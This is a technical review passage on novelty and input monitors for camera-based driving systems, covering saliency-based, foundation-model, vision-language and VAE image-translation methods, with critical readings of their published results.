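Researchers have tried several ways to keep harmless visual changes from raising novelty scores. One is to redraw the image in the style of the training data, which the next section covers. The methods below instead change what the monitor compares.

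### Saliency maps

Chen and colleagues point out that the shape of clouds and the colour of shop signs should not affect steering, but an autoencoder trained on camera images has to copy both. Their 2019 method therefore trains the autoencoder to copy saliency maps instead, which show how much each pixel contributed to the steering network's output. They compute these maps with an algorithm called VisualBackProp, which uses the feature maps produced by each layer of the steering network. Feature maps show where in the image certain patterns occur, and those from deep layers are more closely related to the output but have a low resolution. VisualBackProp averages the feature maps within each layer, enlarges the average from the deepest layer, combines it with the average from the layer before, and repeats the last two steps until the result has the resolution of the image.

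To check that the maps depend on the task, Chen and colleagues trained one network on real steering angles and another on random ones. The edge of the road stood out only in the maps from the network trained on real angles.

In a comparison of Californian roads with an indoor track, saliency maps separated the two better than the original images did, even with mean squared error. When the monitor used both saliency maps and structural similarity, it rejected all 500 indoor test images. Structural similarity also distinguished road images with added noise from clean ones, while mean squared error could not.

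Neither test included a visual change that is irrelevant to driving. Chen and colleagues would have needed to test the method on familiar roads with new skies to show that clouds no longer affect the score. The results on the indoor track and the noise show only that the method still responds to large changes.

A year later, Chen, Yoon and Shao, in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, replaced the autoencoder with a network that predicts the steering error. It receives the saliency map and ten numbers from the steering network's last hidden layer, and learns to predict |y − p(x)|, where y is the recorded steering angle and p(x) the network's answer. Each training step uses ordinary images and then altered versions of them,

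x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

where J is the steering network's training loss. The formula moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss, which supplies examples of large steering errors. On the road, the monitor rejects an image if the predicted error exceeds the 99th percentile of the predictions for training images.

In one example, an alteration too small to see changed the steering angle from 0 to 26 degrees. Ordinary autoencoders' reconstruction errors did not separate images altered this way from training images. Using saliency maps helped, but the scores still overlapped considerably, whereas the error predictor separated the two groups well. When Chen and colleagues brightened images to mimic strong sunlight, the steering output changed as the images washed out. The predicted error rose with it, but the autoencoders did not detect the change. An ordinary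 autoencoder trained on Californian roads even reconstructed the plain indoor track more accurately than its own training images.

A score that predicts error should in principle stay low when a change is harmless. The experiments do not confirm this, because Chen and colleagues counted every rejected image in the tests with unfamiliar datasets as a success, whether or not the steering was wrong. The detector also had an advantage on the altered images because it had trained on the same kind of alteration.

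### ThirdEye and its retest

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, measure the influence of each pixel with a derivative. If f(x) is the steering angle for an image x, the attention map is

h(x) = ∂f(x) / ∂x

Each value in the map is the change in steering angle per small change in one pixel. Values near zero across the ceiling mean that slightly darkening it would barely affect the steering. The values fluctuate sharply between almost identical images, so ThirdEye adds random noise to 20 copies of the image and averages their maps.

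ThirdEye can score each map by its average value, by the average change since the previous map, or by the reconstruction error of a VAE trained on maps from sunny driving. It sets its threshold in the same way as SelfOracle, for a 5% false alarm rate.

ThirdEye is based on the idea that attention concentrates on the lane edges in normal driving and partly moves to the background before a failure. But the average value of an attention map does not depend on where the high values are. The printed formula for the change between maps averages h_t − h_{t−1} without absolute values, so a shift of attention from the road to a hillside cancels out if its strength stays the same. Only the VAE's error depends directly on location. All three scores performed about equally well, which suggests that ThirdEye's success depended more on the overall strength of the attention than on its location.

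The test covered 349 failures in the Udacity simulator. About two thirds came from deliberately faulty steering networks driving in sunshine, and the rest from bad weather and darkness. Stocco and colleagues summarised the results with the F₃ score, 10PR / (9P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. It gives recall more weight because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. In 2024, Grewal and colleagues, two of whom helped develop ThirdEye, retested both monitors in a comparison. The table gives F₃ scores in percent, using the change between maps for ThirdEye.

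| Failures | ThirdEye, 2022 | SelfOracle, 2022 | ThirdEye, 2024 | SelfOracle, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather | 80 | 33 | 66 | 92 |
| Milder weather | 80 | 69 | 47 | 76 |
| Faulty networks in sunshine | 96 | 69 | 84 | 57 |
| Average | 85 | 57 | 66 | 75 |

SelfOracle's F₃ score of 33 in the original test looks like a mistake. Stocco and colleagues report a precision of 23% and a recall of 87% for the same failures, and those figures give an F₃ score of about 67. With that correction, SelfOracle's average would be about 68 instead of 57. The retest also used each simulation's actual frame rate instead of a fixed number of images per second and set a stricter threshold for SelfOracle.

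In the retest, ThirdEye therefore lost its advantage in bad weather but kept its advantage on faulty networks. The remaining advantage makes sense because a faulty network can change the attention map while the camera image remains ordinary, but it is not evidence that attention maps make a monitor disregard harmless changes. In the milder weather of the retest, ThirdEye's alarms were correct far less often than SelfOracle's. Grewal and colleagues also report that ThirdEye took about 105 times as long per image as a small ensemble.

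### Comparing what the original and the copy mean

A semantic autoencoder applies the comparison that Rausch and colleagues used on digits. The monitor raises an alarm if the perception model's outputs for the original image and its reconstruction differ. Rausch and colleagues illustrate the need for this with two images of pedestrians near a zebra crossing. The pixels differ little, but the car has to stop in one image and can drive on in the other.

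They also tie the size of the bottleneck to the number of classes the perception model distinguishes. For n classes, the code should have between log₂ n (rounded up) and n numbers, so three to seven for their seven familiar digits. A code this size should be large enough to separate the classes but too small to keep much else. The rule has no obvious equivalent for a steering angle, which has no fixed list of classes.

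For the robot car, the perception model could mark free space in both the original image and the autoencoder's copy. If the autoencoder turns the black ceiling white, the free space stays the same and the monitor accepts the image. If it replaces the cone with floor, the copy lacks a blocked patch that is in the original, and the monitor raises an alarm. The ceiling's 691 pixels therefore no longer affect whether the monitor detects the loss of the cone's 20.

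This works only if the perception model marks the cone as an obstacle in the original. If the model misses the cone, it labels both versions as free space. The method also needs copies good enough for the model to interpret, and it caused many false alarms even with simple digits. Rausch and colleagues planned to validate it on driving scenes but had tested it only on digits and letters.

### Features from pretrained vision models

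Ranjbar, Yeh and colleagues compared images by learned features instead of pixels, using a network they trained themselves. Recent work takes the features from vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) used four families of these models in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. They computed the features of street scenes from Cityscapes, a mostly German dataset, and modelled how those features are distributed. They treated new images with a low density or similarity score as unfamiliar.

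The simplest of their five scores is the average cosine similarity,

c(x) = (1/n) Σ cos(f(x), f(xᵢ))

where f(x) is the new image's feature vector and the sum runs over the n training images. The most elaborate is a normalizing flow on the features. The choice matters a great deal. With features from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, the average similarity detected artificially inserted objects with an AUROC of 0.60, while the flow reached 0.99.

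The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor wrongly accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images. Both columns use a flow. DINOv2 is a foundation model trained on unlabeled images.

| Unfamiliar images | Grounding DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 16% | 46% |
| Artificially inserted objects | 2% | 69% |
| Light synthetic fog | 36% | 83% |
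| Heavy synthetic fog | 0% | 54% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 5% | 80% |
| Synthetic raindrops on the lens | 0% | 35% |
| Real rain | 35% | 58% |

The best monitor detects small obstacles far better than one would expect from pixel errors. It also detects weather, in keeping with Keser and colleagues' aim of detecting every kind of shift, but its score does not distinguish an obstacle from fog. DINOv2's features were much less sensitive to flare and light fog, but they missed nearly half of the real obstacles. Engineers can choose features that respond less to appearance, but Li and colleagues found that a choice that helps with one kind of unfamiliar image may hurt with another.

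Keser and colleagues also tested whether the score predicts errors. They ran segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, on images from Indian roads. One network's average overlap with the correct regions was 43.6% on all images and 49.4% on the quarter that scored as most familiar. A car would have to reject three out of four images to gain about six percentage points, so the score is only loosely related to the errors.

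### Describing the scene in words

A monitor can also ignore clouds and ceilings by using a description of the scene that leaves them out. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) does this for ships, adapting a monitor that Sinha and colleagues published in 2024. A vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, writes one sentence about the objects and hazards relevant to navigation, leaving out the ship itself and the people on board. A second model converts the sentence into a list of numbers, which the monitor compares with the lists for ordinary scenes. The vision-language model's prompt explicitly defines what counts as relevant, and an engineer can read the sentence to find out why an alarm occurred.

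However, vision-language models do not reliably identify danger. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on recognising hazards and anomalies separately, and found that they often misclassified unusual things as dangerous. The same error makes the ceiling trigger an alarm.

Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, judge the car's action instead of scoring the scene, because a car can drive correctly or incorrectly in the same strange scene. Their vision-language model uses video that ends before the outcome to predict the action the scene requires. The monitor then compares this prediction with what the car did. On 235 generated clips, it found 77% of the inappropriate actions, compared with 54% for a model that judged the video in one step. It was slightly more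 prone to false alarms, accepting 88% of the appropriate actions, compared with 93% for the one-step model. This method tests the third premise directly, but an alarm may come late if the monitor has to wait for the car to act.

### When the steering network overlooks the hazard

The main objection to saliency and attention methods is that they define relevance by what affects the steering network's output. Training in corridors without cones does not reward a network for learning features that respond to cones. If the network's output does not depend on the cone's pixels, the saliency map is almost blank there, and the autoencoder does not receive the cone it should flag. The filtered score can then be worse than the unfiltered one, which the cone raised by at least 0.0056.

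Some evidence suggests that driving networks overlook important things. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) shows failures in which a driving model's attention largely missed important cues, though it acknowledges that the attention map may sometimes be a poor explanation of what the model did. In experiments by Keser and colleagues, the entropy of a segmentation network's output, a measure of its uncertainty, separated images with real obstacles from familiar ones with an AUROC of only 0.60. This may be partly because a small object has little effect on a score for the whole image.

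Saliency maps could still reveal an unfamiliar scene if it disturbs the whole map. Chen and colleagues expect the maps of novel images to look garbled because the network cannot find the features it learned, and this held for the indoor track and for noise. But when a cone stands in an otherwise normal corridor, the edges of the floor are still there and can produce a normal map. Neither the saliency experiments nor ThirdEye's tests included the most important case, an unfamiliar obstacle on a familiar road.

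Engineers could instead learn relevance from where people look. *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations* (2017) gives examples of pedestrians who are in view but do not affect the driving decision, such as one walking in the same direction as the car. Human attention can distinguish these pedestrians from relevant ones, which a list of object types cannot do. But people focus on one place at a time, so *Looking at the right stuff* (2019) combines their gaze with objects known to influence driving. An unfamiliar hazard may be missing from both the gaze data and the known objects. *DADA* (2019), which predicts drivers' attention in accident videos, reports cases where the predicted attention did not cover the object involved in the crash.

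Features from a separate, broadly trained model work better because they do not depend on what the steering network learned. Grounding DINO's features reached an AUROC of 0.95 on obstacle images, compared with 0.60 for the segmentation network's entropy on the same images. However, they also respond to fog and flare. A laser scanner offers another independent check for obstacles in the car's path, since a solid object there is relevant whether or not any network recognises it.

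There is also a case for not filtering at all. A black ceiling cannot hurt the car, but it indicates that the car is in a different building, where other things may be different too. Suppose one image in 1,000 contains an unfamiliar obstacle in the training buildings, and one in 50 in buildings with black ceilings. An unfamiliar obstacle is then 20 times as likely under a black ceiling, which could justify driving more slowly, but not stopping at every image, since 49 out of 50 still contain no such obstacle.

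### Hard cases for "irrelevant"

"Irrelevant" can mean that a change leaves the correct action the same, or that it leaves the network's output the same. Saliency methods measure only the effect on the output. The two meanings come apart in several cases:

| Change | Effect on the correct action | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar cone ahead | The car should avoid it | The network steers as before |
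| Mural of a pedestrian | None | The car brakes for a painting |
| Stickers on a stop sign | None, the car must still stop | The network misses the sign |
| Glare that hides a pedestrian | The car should slow down | The network treats the road as empty |
| Rain | Same steering, lower speed | The car keeps its dry-road speed |

A realistic mural of a person on a wall should not change how the car drives, but if it makes the car brake sharply in traffic, the monitor needs to detect the error. A novelty score may not detect it, because the painting has the familiar features of a person. A semantic autoencoder may also fail, since an accurate reconstruction of the mural leads the perception model to the same wrong answer as the original. Distance measurements could show that the figure is part of a flat wall.

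A tiny visual change, such as stickers, can matter more than a large one. If stickers alter five pixels of the small image and the copy is off by 0.5 at each, they add 0.0005 to the error, about a ninetieth of what the ceiling adds. Chen and colleagues tested the closest parallel, invisible alterations, and found that a detector trained on steering errors succeeded where autoencoders failed. That success may not carry over to real stickers, because they are visible and cover only part of the image.

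Glare can remove the relevant object from the image. A saliency map cannot highlight a pedestrian the camera did not record, and comparing the original image with a copy doesn't help if the pedestrian is missing from both. A monitor has to treat the glare itself as relevant because of what it may hide. A monitor designed to disregard lighting would be dangerous here, and DINOv2's low sensitivity to lens flare would be a defect.

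Rain changes how a road looks and reduces its grip. With a friction coefficient μ, the braking distance from speed v is v² / 2μg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 miles per hour, the cruising speed in ThirdEye's tests, this is about 13 metres if μ is 0.7 and 23 metres if μ is 0.4, plausible values for a dry and a wet road. Rain may therefore be irrelevant to a network that only steers, but not to the component that chooses the speed. Stocco and colleagues describe the simulator's rain as falling particles, with a darker sky in the severe version, and mention no change in grip. A monitor that learned from such a simulator to treat light rain as harmless would be wrong on real roads, where rain also lengthens the braking distance.

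Relevance also depends on what the car is about to do. A pedestrian on the pavement of a side street does not affect the correct action while the car drives straight on, but becomes decisive if the car turns into that street. A fixed filter on the image cannot account for this, because the image is the same in both cases.

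## Translating unfamiliar images into familiar ones

McAllister and colleagues' system handles the black ceiling by redrawing each camera image as several others that look like the training data. A collision predictor then uses these instead of the original. If every training building had a white ceiling, the redrawn ceilings should also be white, with walls and obstacles left where they were. The predictor also uses the car's planned actions, so the same object can affect the prediction for one manoeuvre but not another.

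### Why an ensemble was not enough

The collision predictor has a forerunner from the same laboratory. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) let drones and a small car learn about obstacles by hitting them at low speed. Their network outputs a number f that rises with the danger, and the logistic function L(f) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ) converts it into a collision probability. An ensemble with dropout supplies many values of f, and the robot acts on a cautious estimate:

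P = L(mean of f + λ · standard deviation of f)

If the mean is −6, the ordinary estimate is 0.25%. With a standard deviation of 4 and λ = 1, the cautious estimate is L(−2), or 12%. The robot's penalty for a collision grows with the square of its speed, so a higher estimate makes it drive more slowly.

Kahn and colleagues expected an ensemble to be uncertain in new environments, but McAllister and colleagues, who include Kahn, were later more sceptical. The training data determine which weights are plausible, but nothing ensures that networks with plausible weights will disagree about an image from a new environment. The standard remedy is to retrain the networks with data from that environment. Engineers do not have those data in advance, and collecting them while driving would require the car to crash.

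### From one unfamiliar image to many familiar ones

Let x* be the unfamiliar image and x a familiar-looking image of the same situation. For a system trained in cities, x* might show a country road and x a city street with the same layout. Using a single substitute would be risky, because if a foreign traffic sign means stop but the closest familiar sign means go, the car will probably crash. McAllister and colleagues therefore use a distribution of substitutes, p(x | x*), which should be broad when the image is hard to interpret.

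For a familiar image, the predictor averages over the plausible weights w:

p(y | x, A) = ∫ p(y | x, A, w) p(w | D) dw

Here y is the outcome of interest, such as the time to collision, A is the sequence of planned actions and D is the training data. For an unfamiliar image, the method also averages over the substitutes:

p(y | x*, A) = ∫ p(y | x, A) p(x | x*) dx

A model cannot learn p(x | x*) from examples because the unfamiliar images are missing during training, but the distribution can be calculated under two assumptions.

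The first is that familiar and unfamiliar images share the same hidden factors z, for instance the positions of the walls and obstacles. Once z is known, x* holds no further information about x, so

p(x | x*) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z | x*) dz

The decoder of a VAE trained on familiar images supplies p(x | z). The second assumption is that the VAE's encoder, q(z | ·), can also infer the hidden factors of an unfamiliar image, although it learned only from familiar ones. Together, the steps give

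p(y | x*, A) = ∭ p(y | x, A, w) p(w | D) p(x | z) q(z | x*) dw dx dz

McAllister and colleagues do not assume that the decoder, p(x | z), also describes the unfamiliar images, x*. If p(x* | z) equalled p(x | z) and z had the same distribution in both environments, x* would follow the training distribution and so would not be unfamiliar.

The car approximates the triple integral by sampling. It encodes the camera image as a distribution over 32 hidden variables, draws a value z from that distribution and decodes it into an image. It then gives that image to a predictor with randomly drawn weights. A hundred samples produce a distribution of predicted times to collision.

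If all the training ceilings were white, using any of the encoder's 32 variables for ceiling colour would not have improved the VAE's copies, so the decoder should make a black ceiling white. If the training ceilings had ranged from white to black, the encoder would probably record the colour and the copy would keep it. That would do little harm, since the predictor would also have been trained on black ceilings.

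Both the weights and the redrawn images contribute to the spread of the predictions:

Var(y) = E[Var(y | x)] + Var(E[y | x])

The first term is the average disagreement between plausible predictors for a given redrawn image, plus any randomness they all predict. The second measures how much the average prediction changes between redrawn images. Even a single network with fixed weights can therefore produce a useful spread of predictions if the VAE produces several interpretations of the scene.

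McAllister and colleagues considered using the reconstruction error, the difference between x* and x, as the uncertainty. They decided against it because an image can change greatly without affecting how the car should drive, as when a black ceiling is redrawn in white. In their examples, the redrawn images often had different colours but gave the same collision prediction.

### When the car asks for help

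The car asks a human to intervene when

μ − β · σ < 2 seconds

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted time to collision. The number β sets how cautious the car is, and a later section covers how to choose it. In the following invented example β is 1.5, and four redrawn images stand in for the hundred samples.

| Scene | Predicted times (s) | μ | σ | μ − 1.5σ | Help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
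| Black ceiling, empty corridor | 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.07 | 3.9 | No |
| Unfamiliar cone ahead | 2.2, 2.4, 3.8, 4.0 | 3.1 | 0.81 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Familiar wall close ahead | 1.7, 1.8, 1.8, 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.07 | 1.7 | Yes |

The VAE redraws the cone as a familiar object in two of the images and as floor in the other two. The cone's average time to collision is above the limit, so only the spread causes the alarm. With β = 1, the result would be 2.3 seconds and the car would drive on. The wall's average time to collision is enough to cause an alarm without the spread, though a pure novelty score would give no basis for one.

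### New textures, new cones and a new building

McAllister and colleagues presented three tests at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation in 2019. The tests compared four collision predictors with and without the VAE, as well as a monitor that used only the VAE's NLL. The predictors were a single network, an ensemble, concrete dropout (which learns how many units to switch off) and Bayes by Backprop (which learns a distribution for every weight).

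In the first test, a simulated car drove at constant speed and could steer up to 30 degrees either way. It collected data in three environments, and the test took place in a fourth with the same geometry but different wall and floor textures. Each environment supplied 30,000 short motions of 16 steering actions. Adding the VAE improved all four predictors, and the NLL monitor did much worse than everything else.

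Unlike new textures, the unfamiliar cones in the second test should affect driving. The VAE again improved on the plain predictors, at least where the car drove itself most of the time. In an illustrated drive, uncertainty was low in the environment without cones and rose in the environment with cones when one came into view.

The third test used recordings from a real remote-controlled car, with 53,018 motions from one building for training and 29,138 from another for testing. The buildings had different corridor widths, floors, walls and ceilings. In the examples McAllister and colleagues show, the redrawn images changed the colour and shine of the floor but kept doors and other obstacles. The table gives the percentage of crashes averted at each autonomy rate.

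| Method | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL alone | 23.6 | 18.2 | 13.3 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| Single network | 85.3 | 80.0 | 73.9 | 64.9 | 50.7 |
| Single network + NLL | 81.3 | 73.3 | 62.0 | 35.5 | 7.6 |
| Single network + VAE | 87.5 | 81.8 | 76.1 | 66.8 | 50.8 |
| Dropout | 82.0 | 78.5 | 74.9 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Dropout + VAE | 88.9 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 70.9 | 56.6 |
| Ensemble | 89.6 | 86.2 | 81.7 | 75.3 | 65.2 |
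| Ensemble + VAE | 91.4 | 87.8 | 83.0 | 76.6 | 64.0 |

### A large gap and a small gain

At 50% autonomy, the full method averts 91.4% of crashes, while NLL averts 23.6%. Redrawing images accounts for little of this gap. A single network that predicts collisions, with no VAE and no estimate of its own uncertainty, averts 85.3%. Using an ensemble adds 4.3 percentage points, and redrawing images with the VAE adds another 1.8.

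The comparison is also uneven, because the predictors learned from recorded collisions and take the planned actions into account, while the NLL is the same whether the car is about to turn towards a wall or away from it. The comparison is strong evidence against using NLL alone to prevent collisions, but judging the translation itself requires comparing each predictor with and without the VAE.

By that standard, the gain is small but fairly consistent. From 50% to 80% autonomy, the VAE improves all four predictors at every level, by 1.3 to 6.9 points. Dropout gains the most at 50% and the ensemble the least. The gain disappears at 90%, where the ensemble falls from 65.2% to 64.0%, dropout and Bayes by Backprop lose 0.2 points each, and the single network gains 0.1.

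The table has no error bars, and differences of one or two points could easily be chance. If 1,000 of the test motions had ended in a crash, a result of 90% would have a standard error of about one point. The predictors agree, which makes pure chance less likely, but all four were tested in the same building, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate confirmations would be. The cones also gave the opposite pattern, with the advantage appearing at high autonomy. A car that asked for help a tenth of the time would already be tiresome to supervise, so losing the gain at 90% autonomy matters in practice.

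Redrawing can also make crash prevention worse when the images are already familiar. In the training building at 80% autonomy, the single network averted 96.0% of crashes using the original images and 91.9% using redrawn ones. The ensemble's rate fell from 97.8% to 96.6%. This is probably because a copy made from 32 numbers lacks some detail the predictor could have used.

### Worse than stopping at random

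A monitor that ignores the image and stops the car at random half the time should avert about half of the crashes, but NLL averts only 23.6%. At 80% autonomy, random stopping should avert about 20%, and NLL averts 8.8%. Even at 90% autonomy, NLL averts 7.6%, which is below the 10% expected by chance.

This comparison depends on the meaning of the autonomy rate, which McAllister and colleagues define inconsistently. Their text and table describe it as the share of time the car drives itself. A footnote equates the share of time the car does not drive itself with a "false positive rate" of FP / (FP + TP), where FP counts unnecessary stops and TP counts necessary ones. The usual false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), where TN counts the motions that the car rightly continues.

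Suppose 100 of 1,000 motions would end in a crash, and the car stops at random in half of those 100 and half of the other 900. It makes 50 necessary stops and 450 unnecessary ones. The car stops 50% of the time, and the usual false positive rate, 450/900, is also 50%. The footnote's formula gives 450/500, or 90%, and random stopping gives the same 90% at any stopping rate. If the table followed that formula, random stopping would not be a straight line from one corner of the graph to the other, and NLL might not be worse than chance. The formula is probably a mistake, since every other description refers to time. McAllister and colleagues also point out that a stop affects several time steps, so their graph is not a true ROC curve and the figures for random stopping are approximate.

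On the ordinary reading, the half of the images with the highest NLL accounted for 23.6% of the crashes and the other half for 76.4%, so crashes were more common when NLL was low. A monitor that stopped for the *most* familiar images would have worked fairly well. The unfamiliar building does not explain this result, because NLL did even worse in the training building, where it averted 18.3% of crashes at 50% autonomy.

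One possible explanation is that a blank wall fills the image just before many of the crashes. A plain surface is easy to reconstruct and gets a low NLL, whereas a long corridor full of doors and reflections is harder to reconstruct but leaves plenty of room to drive. This is conjecture that McAllister and colleagues do not offer, but it fits the finding of Serrà and colleagues that simple images get high likelihoods. Plotting NLL against time to collision would test it, as would subtracting each image's compressed file size from its NLL. If the explanation is right, the table shows a weakness of NLL near walls and is less informative about novelty scores in general.

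Adding NLL also made a good predictor worse. McAllister and colleagues combined it with the single network and looked for the best pairs of thresholds, apparently in the training building, where the combination did almost exactly as well as the network alone. In the new building at 80% autonomy, the combination averted 35.5% of crashes, compared with 64.9% for the network alone. Perhaps many NLLs rose in the new building, so thresholds that had been harmless now stopped the car for reasons unrelated to collisions. Even so, the NLL distributions in the two buildings overlapped too much to distinguish the buildings reliably.

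### What the translation can lose

The method protects the collision predictor from unfamiliar images by passing them first to the encoder, but the encoder is also a neural network and may respond just as unpredictably. In principle, it should give an image it cannot interpret a broad code, so that the redrawn images vary. However, it learned how broad to make its codes only from familiar images, and it can assign a narrow code to a scene it gets completely wrong.

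McAllister and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the method worked in practice. They also examined the codes by mapping the 32 hidden variables onto a plane. The codes for images of the new building were often unusual, but few fell in regions that the training images had never occupied, so the decoder had learned to turn most of them into plausible images. This answers only half of the objection, because the decoder could still produce a plausible image of an empty corridor when the real corridor has a cone in it.

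They suggest improving the method by replacing the encoder with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slower sampling method that searches for values of z that fit the image. The search needs p(x* | z), the probability of the unfamiliar image given the hidden factors, which the method treats as unknown. If engineers used the decoder's p(x | z) instead, the search would favour values of z whose images match the original pixel by pixel, so a black ceiling would again count heavily.

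Decoding can also erase a new obstacle. The assumption of shared hidden factors is plausible for a covariate shift, where the same corridor appears in other colours, but doubtful for a semantic shift. If the hidden variables cannot represent a cone, the decoder may turn it into a chair, which is safe enough, or into floor. If it becomes floor, all the redrawn images show an empty corridor, the spread is small and the car drives on. The members of a plain ensemble run on the original image might have disagreed about the cone, so the translation can remove the evidence that would have caused an alarm.

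McAllister and colleagues concede that some images have no meaningful familiar counterpart, and they again propose sampling many interpretations. The cone test partly supports them, because the VAE would hardly have helped if it had usually erased the cones. But the test involved only one kind of brightly coloured object in a simulator, and the method might do worse with a hole in the floor or a glass door.

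McAllister and colleagues also assumed that every intervention succeeds. Nobody took over from the car in these tests. They ran each monitor on recordings, which in the simulator came from a car that steered at random, and counted a crash as averted if the monitor would have issued a takeover request in time. A person who has two seconds to notice the request, look up and steer will sometimes fail. The assumption favours all the methods in the table, so it affects their ranking less than their percentages, which are best read as upper limits.

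Finally, the method is not guaranteed to give the right uncertainty. The integral would do so if both assumptions held and the networks accurately represented every distribution in it, but none of this is certain for a foreign image. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge this and know of no earlier method with such a guarantee for neural networks and camera images.

### Running the predictor on both images

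A simpler check runs the predictor on the original image and on its reconstruction, then compares the two outputs. The semantic autoencoder of Rausch and colleagues works this way, and *MagNet* (Meng, 2017) used the idea earlier to protect a classifier against adversarial attacks. An autoencoder trained on normal images makes an altered image more like normal ones. If this changes the classifier's probabilities a lot, the image is suspect. The detector measures the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This detector was more sensitive to powerful attacks than one that used reconstruction error, but an attacker who knew the autoencoder could still defeat the defence.

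Kühne, März and Gühmann, in *Securing Deep Learning Models with Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection*, applied the comparison to ordinary disturbances such as sensor noise. For a classifier, the monitor accepts an answer only if the original and its copy get the same label, so it needs no threshold. They tested it on handwritten digits with a VAE that had only four hidden variables. With strong noise added to the images, the outcomes were as follows:

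| Label of the original | Label of the copy | Monitor | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Accepts | 76.1% |
| Correct | Wrong | Rejects | 14.8% |
| Wrong | Correct | Rejects | 5.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong in another way | Rejects | 2.4% |
| Wrong | The same wrong label | Accepts | 1.1% |

The classifier alone was right on 91.0% of the images, and on 98.6% of those the monitor accepted. The monitor caught seven of every eight errors, but about two thirds of its rejections were unnecessary. A threshold on the reconstruction error, set to pass 90% of the training images, rejected all of these noisy images.

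Replacing an image with its copy evidently does not always help. In the same results, the classifier would have been right on 81.7% of the images if it had judged only the copies, nearly ten points fewer than on the noisy originals. A VAE with four variables is an extreme case. Comparing the copy with the original can be useful even when the classifier is less accurate on the copy.

The check is unreliable with few classes, because two wrong answers are then more likely to agree. Kühne and colleagues found that six classes were about the minimum. Even with ten classes, the check failed badly on pen movements in which they had reversed one of the two coordinates in time. The monitor accepted 60% of these samples, and the classifier was wrong on 73% of the accepted ones. A predictor that answers only "collision" or "no collision" has two classes, so if it is wrong on both images, its answers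 agree and the check misses the error.

Time to collision suits the method better. For a numerical output, Kühne and colleagues estimate the error by multiplying the difference between the predictions before and after reconstruction by a constant fitted on ordinary data. They tried this on a network that predicts the temperature of an exhaust catalyst. The estimate was off by an average of 0.63 for clean data and 0.67 for noisy data, but by 1.26 when one input arrived two seconds late. In a car, an alarm would mean that reconstruction changed the predicted time to collision by more than, say, a second.

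Comparing predictions and judging only redrawn images fail in different situations:

| Prediction from the original | Redrawn images | Judging redrawn images only | Comparing predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the new cone | Cone replaced by floor | No alarm, crash | Alarm |
| Misses the cone | Cone replaced by a chair | Alarm | Alarm |
| Misses the cone | Cone replaced by floor | No alarm, crash | No alarm, crash |
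| Mistakes a black ceiling for an obstacle | White ceiling, free path | No alarm | Needless alarm |

An engineer could have the car act on whichever of the two images gives the shorter time to collision. This would save the car in the first case but cause a false alarm in the last. In the third case, neither network has registered the cone, so only another sensor or a more broadly trained model could help.

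### Repairing images before the car drives on them

*Generalizable Image Repair for Robust Visual Autonomous Racing* (Sobolewski, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested the translation step on its own by placing a repair network between a simulated racing car's camera and its steering network. One repair network was a VAE trained only on clean images, much as in McAllister's method, but it produced a single repaired image and no estimate of uncertainty. Another was a CycleGAN, which learns to translate between clean and corrupted images in both directions. Its training added a penalty whenever the steering network reacted differently to the repaired image than to the clean one. The table shows how far the car strayed from the centre of the track, in metres.

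| Repair | Clean | Darkness | Pixel noise | Rain | Fog | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 | 3.06 | 1.57 | 2.26 | 1.14 | 2.12 | 2.05 |
| VAE | 1.40 | 3.15 | 2.09 | 1.84 | 1.94 | 2.22 | 2.17 |
| CycleGAN with steering penalty | 1.24 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.09 | 1.83 | 1.39 |

The VAE helped in rain but made the driving worse in darkness, noise, fog and snow. Without image repair, the car did better in fog than in clear conditions, which suggests that differences of a few tenths of a metre mean little. Still, the test gives no evidence that a VAE trained on clean images reliably improves driving on corrupted ones. The CycleGAN did much better, but it needed corrupted images for training, and the steering penalty needed a clean version of each. Its advantage over no repair was much smaller in fog and snow, which its training apparently left out, than in darkness.

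*UDA-Restoration* (Bibi and Kamal, 2026) does the same with a diffusion model for road images, whose training includes real and synthetic degradations. Bibi and Kamal report that restored images improve semantic segmentation. For snow scenes and lens distortion outside the training set, their evidence is a visual comparison. Such systems extend the range of conditions a car can handle, but they need examples of those conditions. McAllister and colleagues wanted a method for conditions nobody had recorded.

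More powerful image generators can still alter the scene. *Back to the Source* (2022) uses diffusion to move test images back towards the training distribution, but reports that the classifier sometimes recognises the result less well than the original. It therefore averages the classifier's probabilities for the two images. Averaging collision probabilities can hide a disagreement between the images, since 0.9 for the original and 0.1 for the copy average to 0.5. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) translate in the other direction, turning clear road scenes into fog, rain, snow and night to produce training data. They had to blend the generated images with the originals to reduce hallucinations (content the generator invented).

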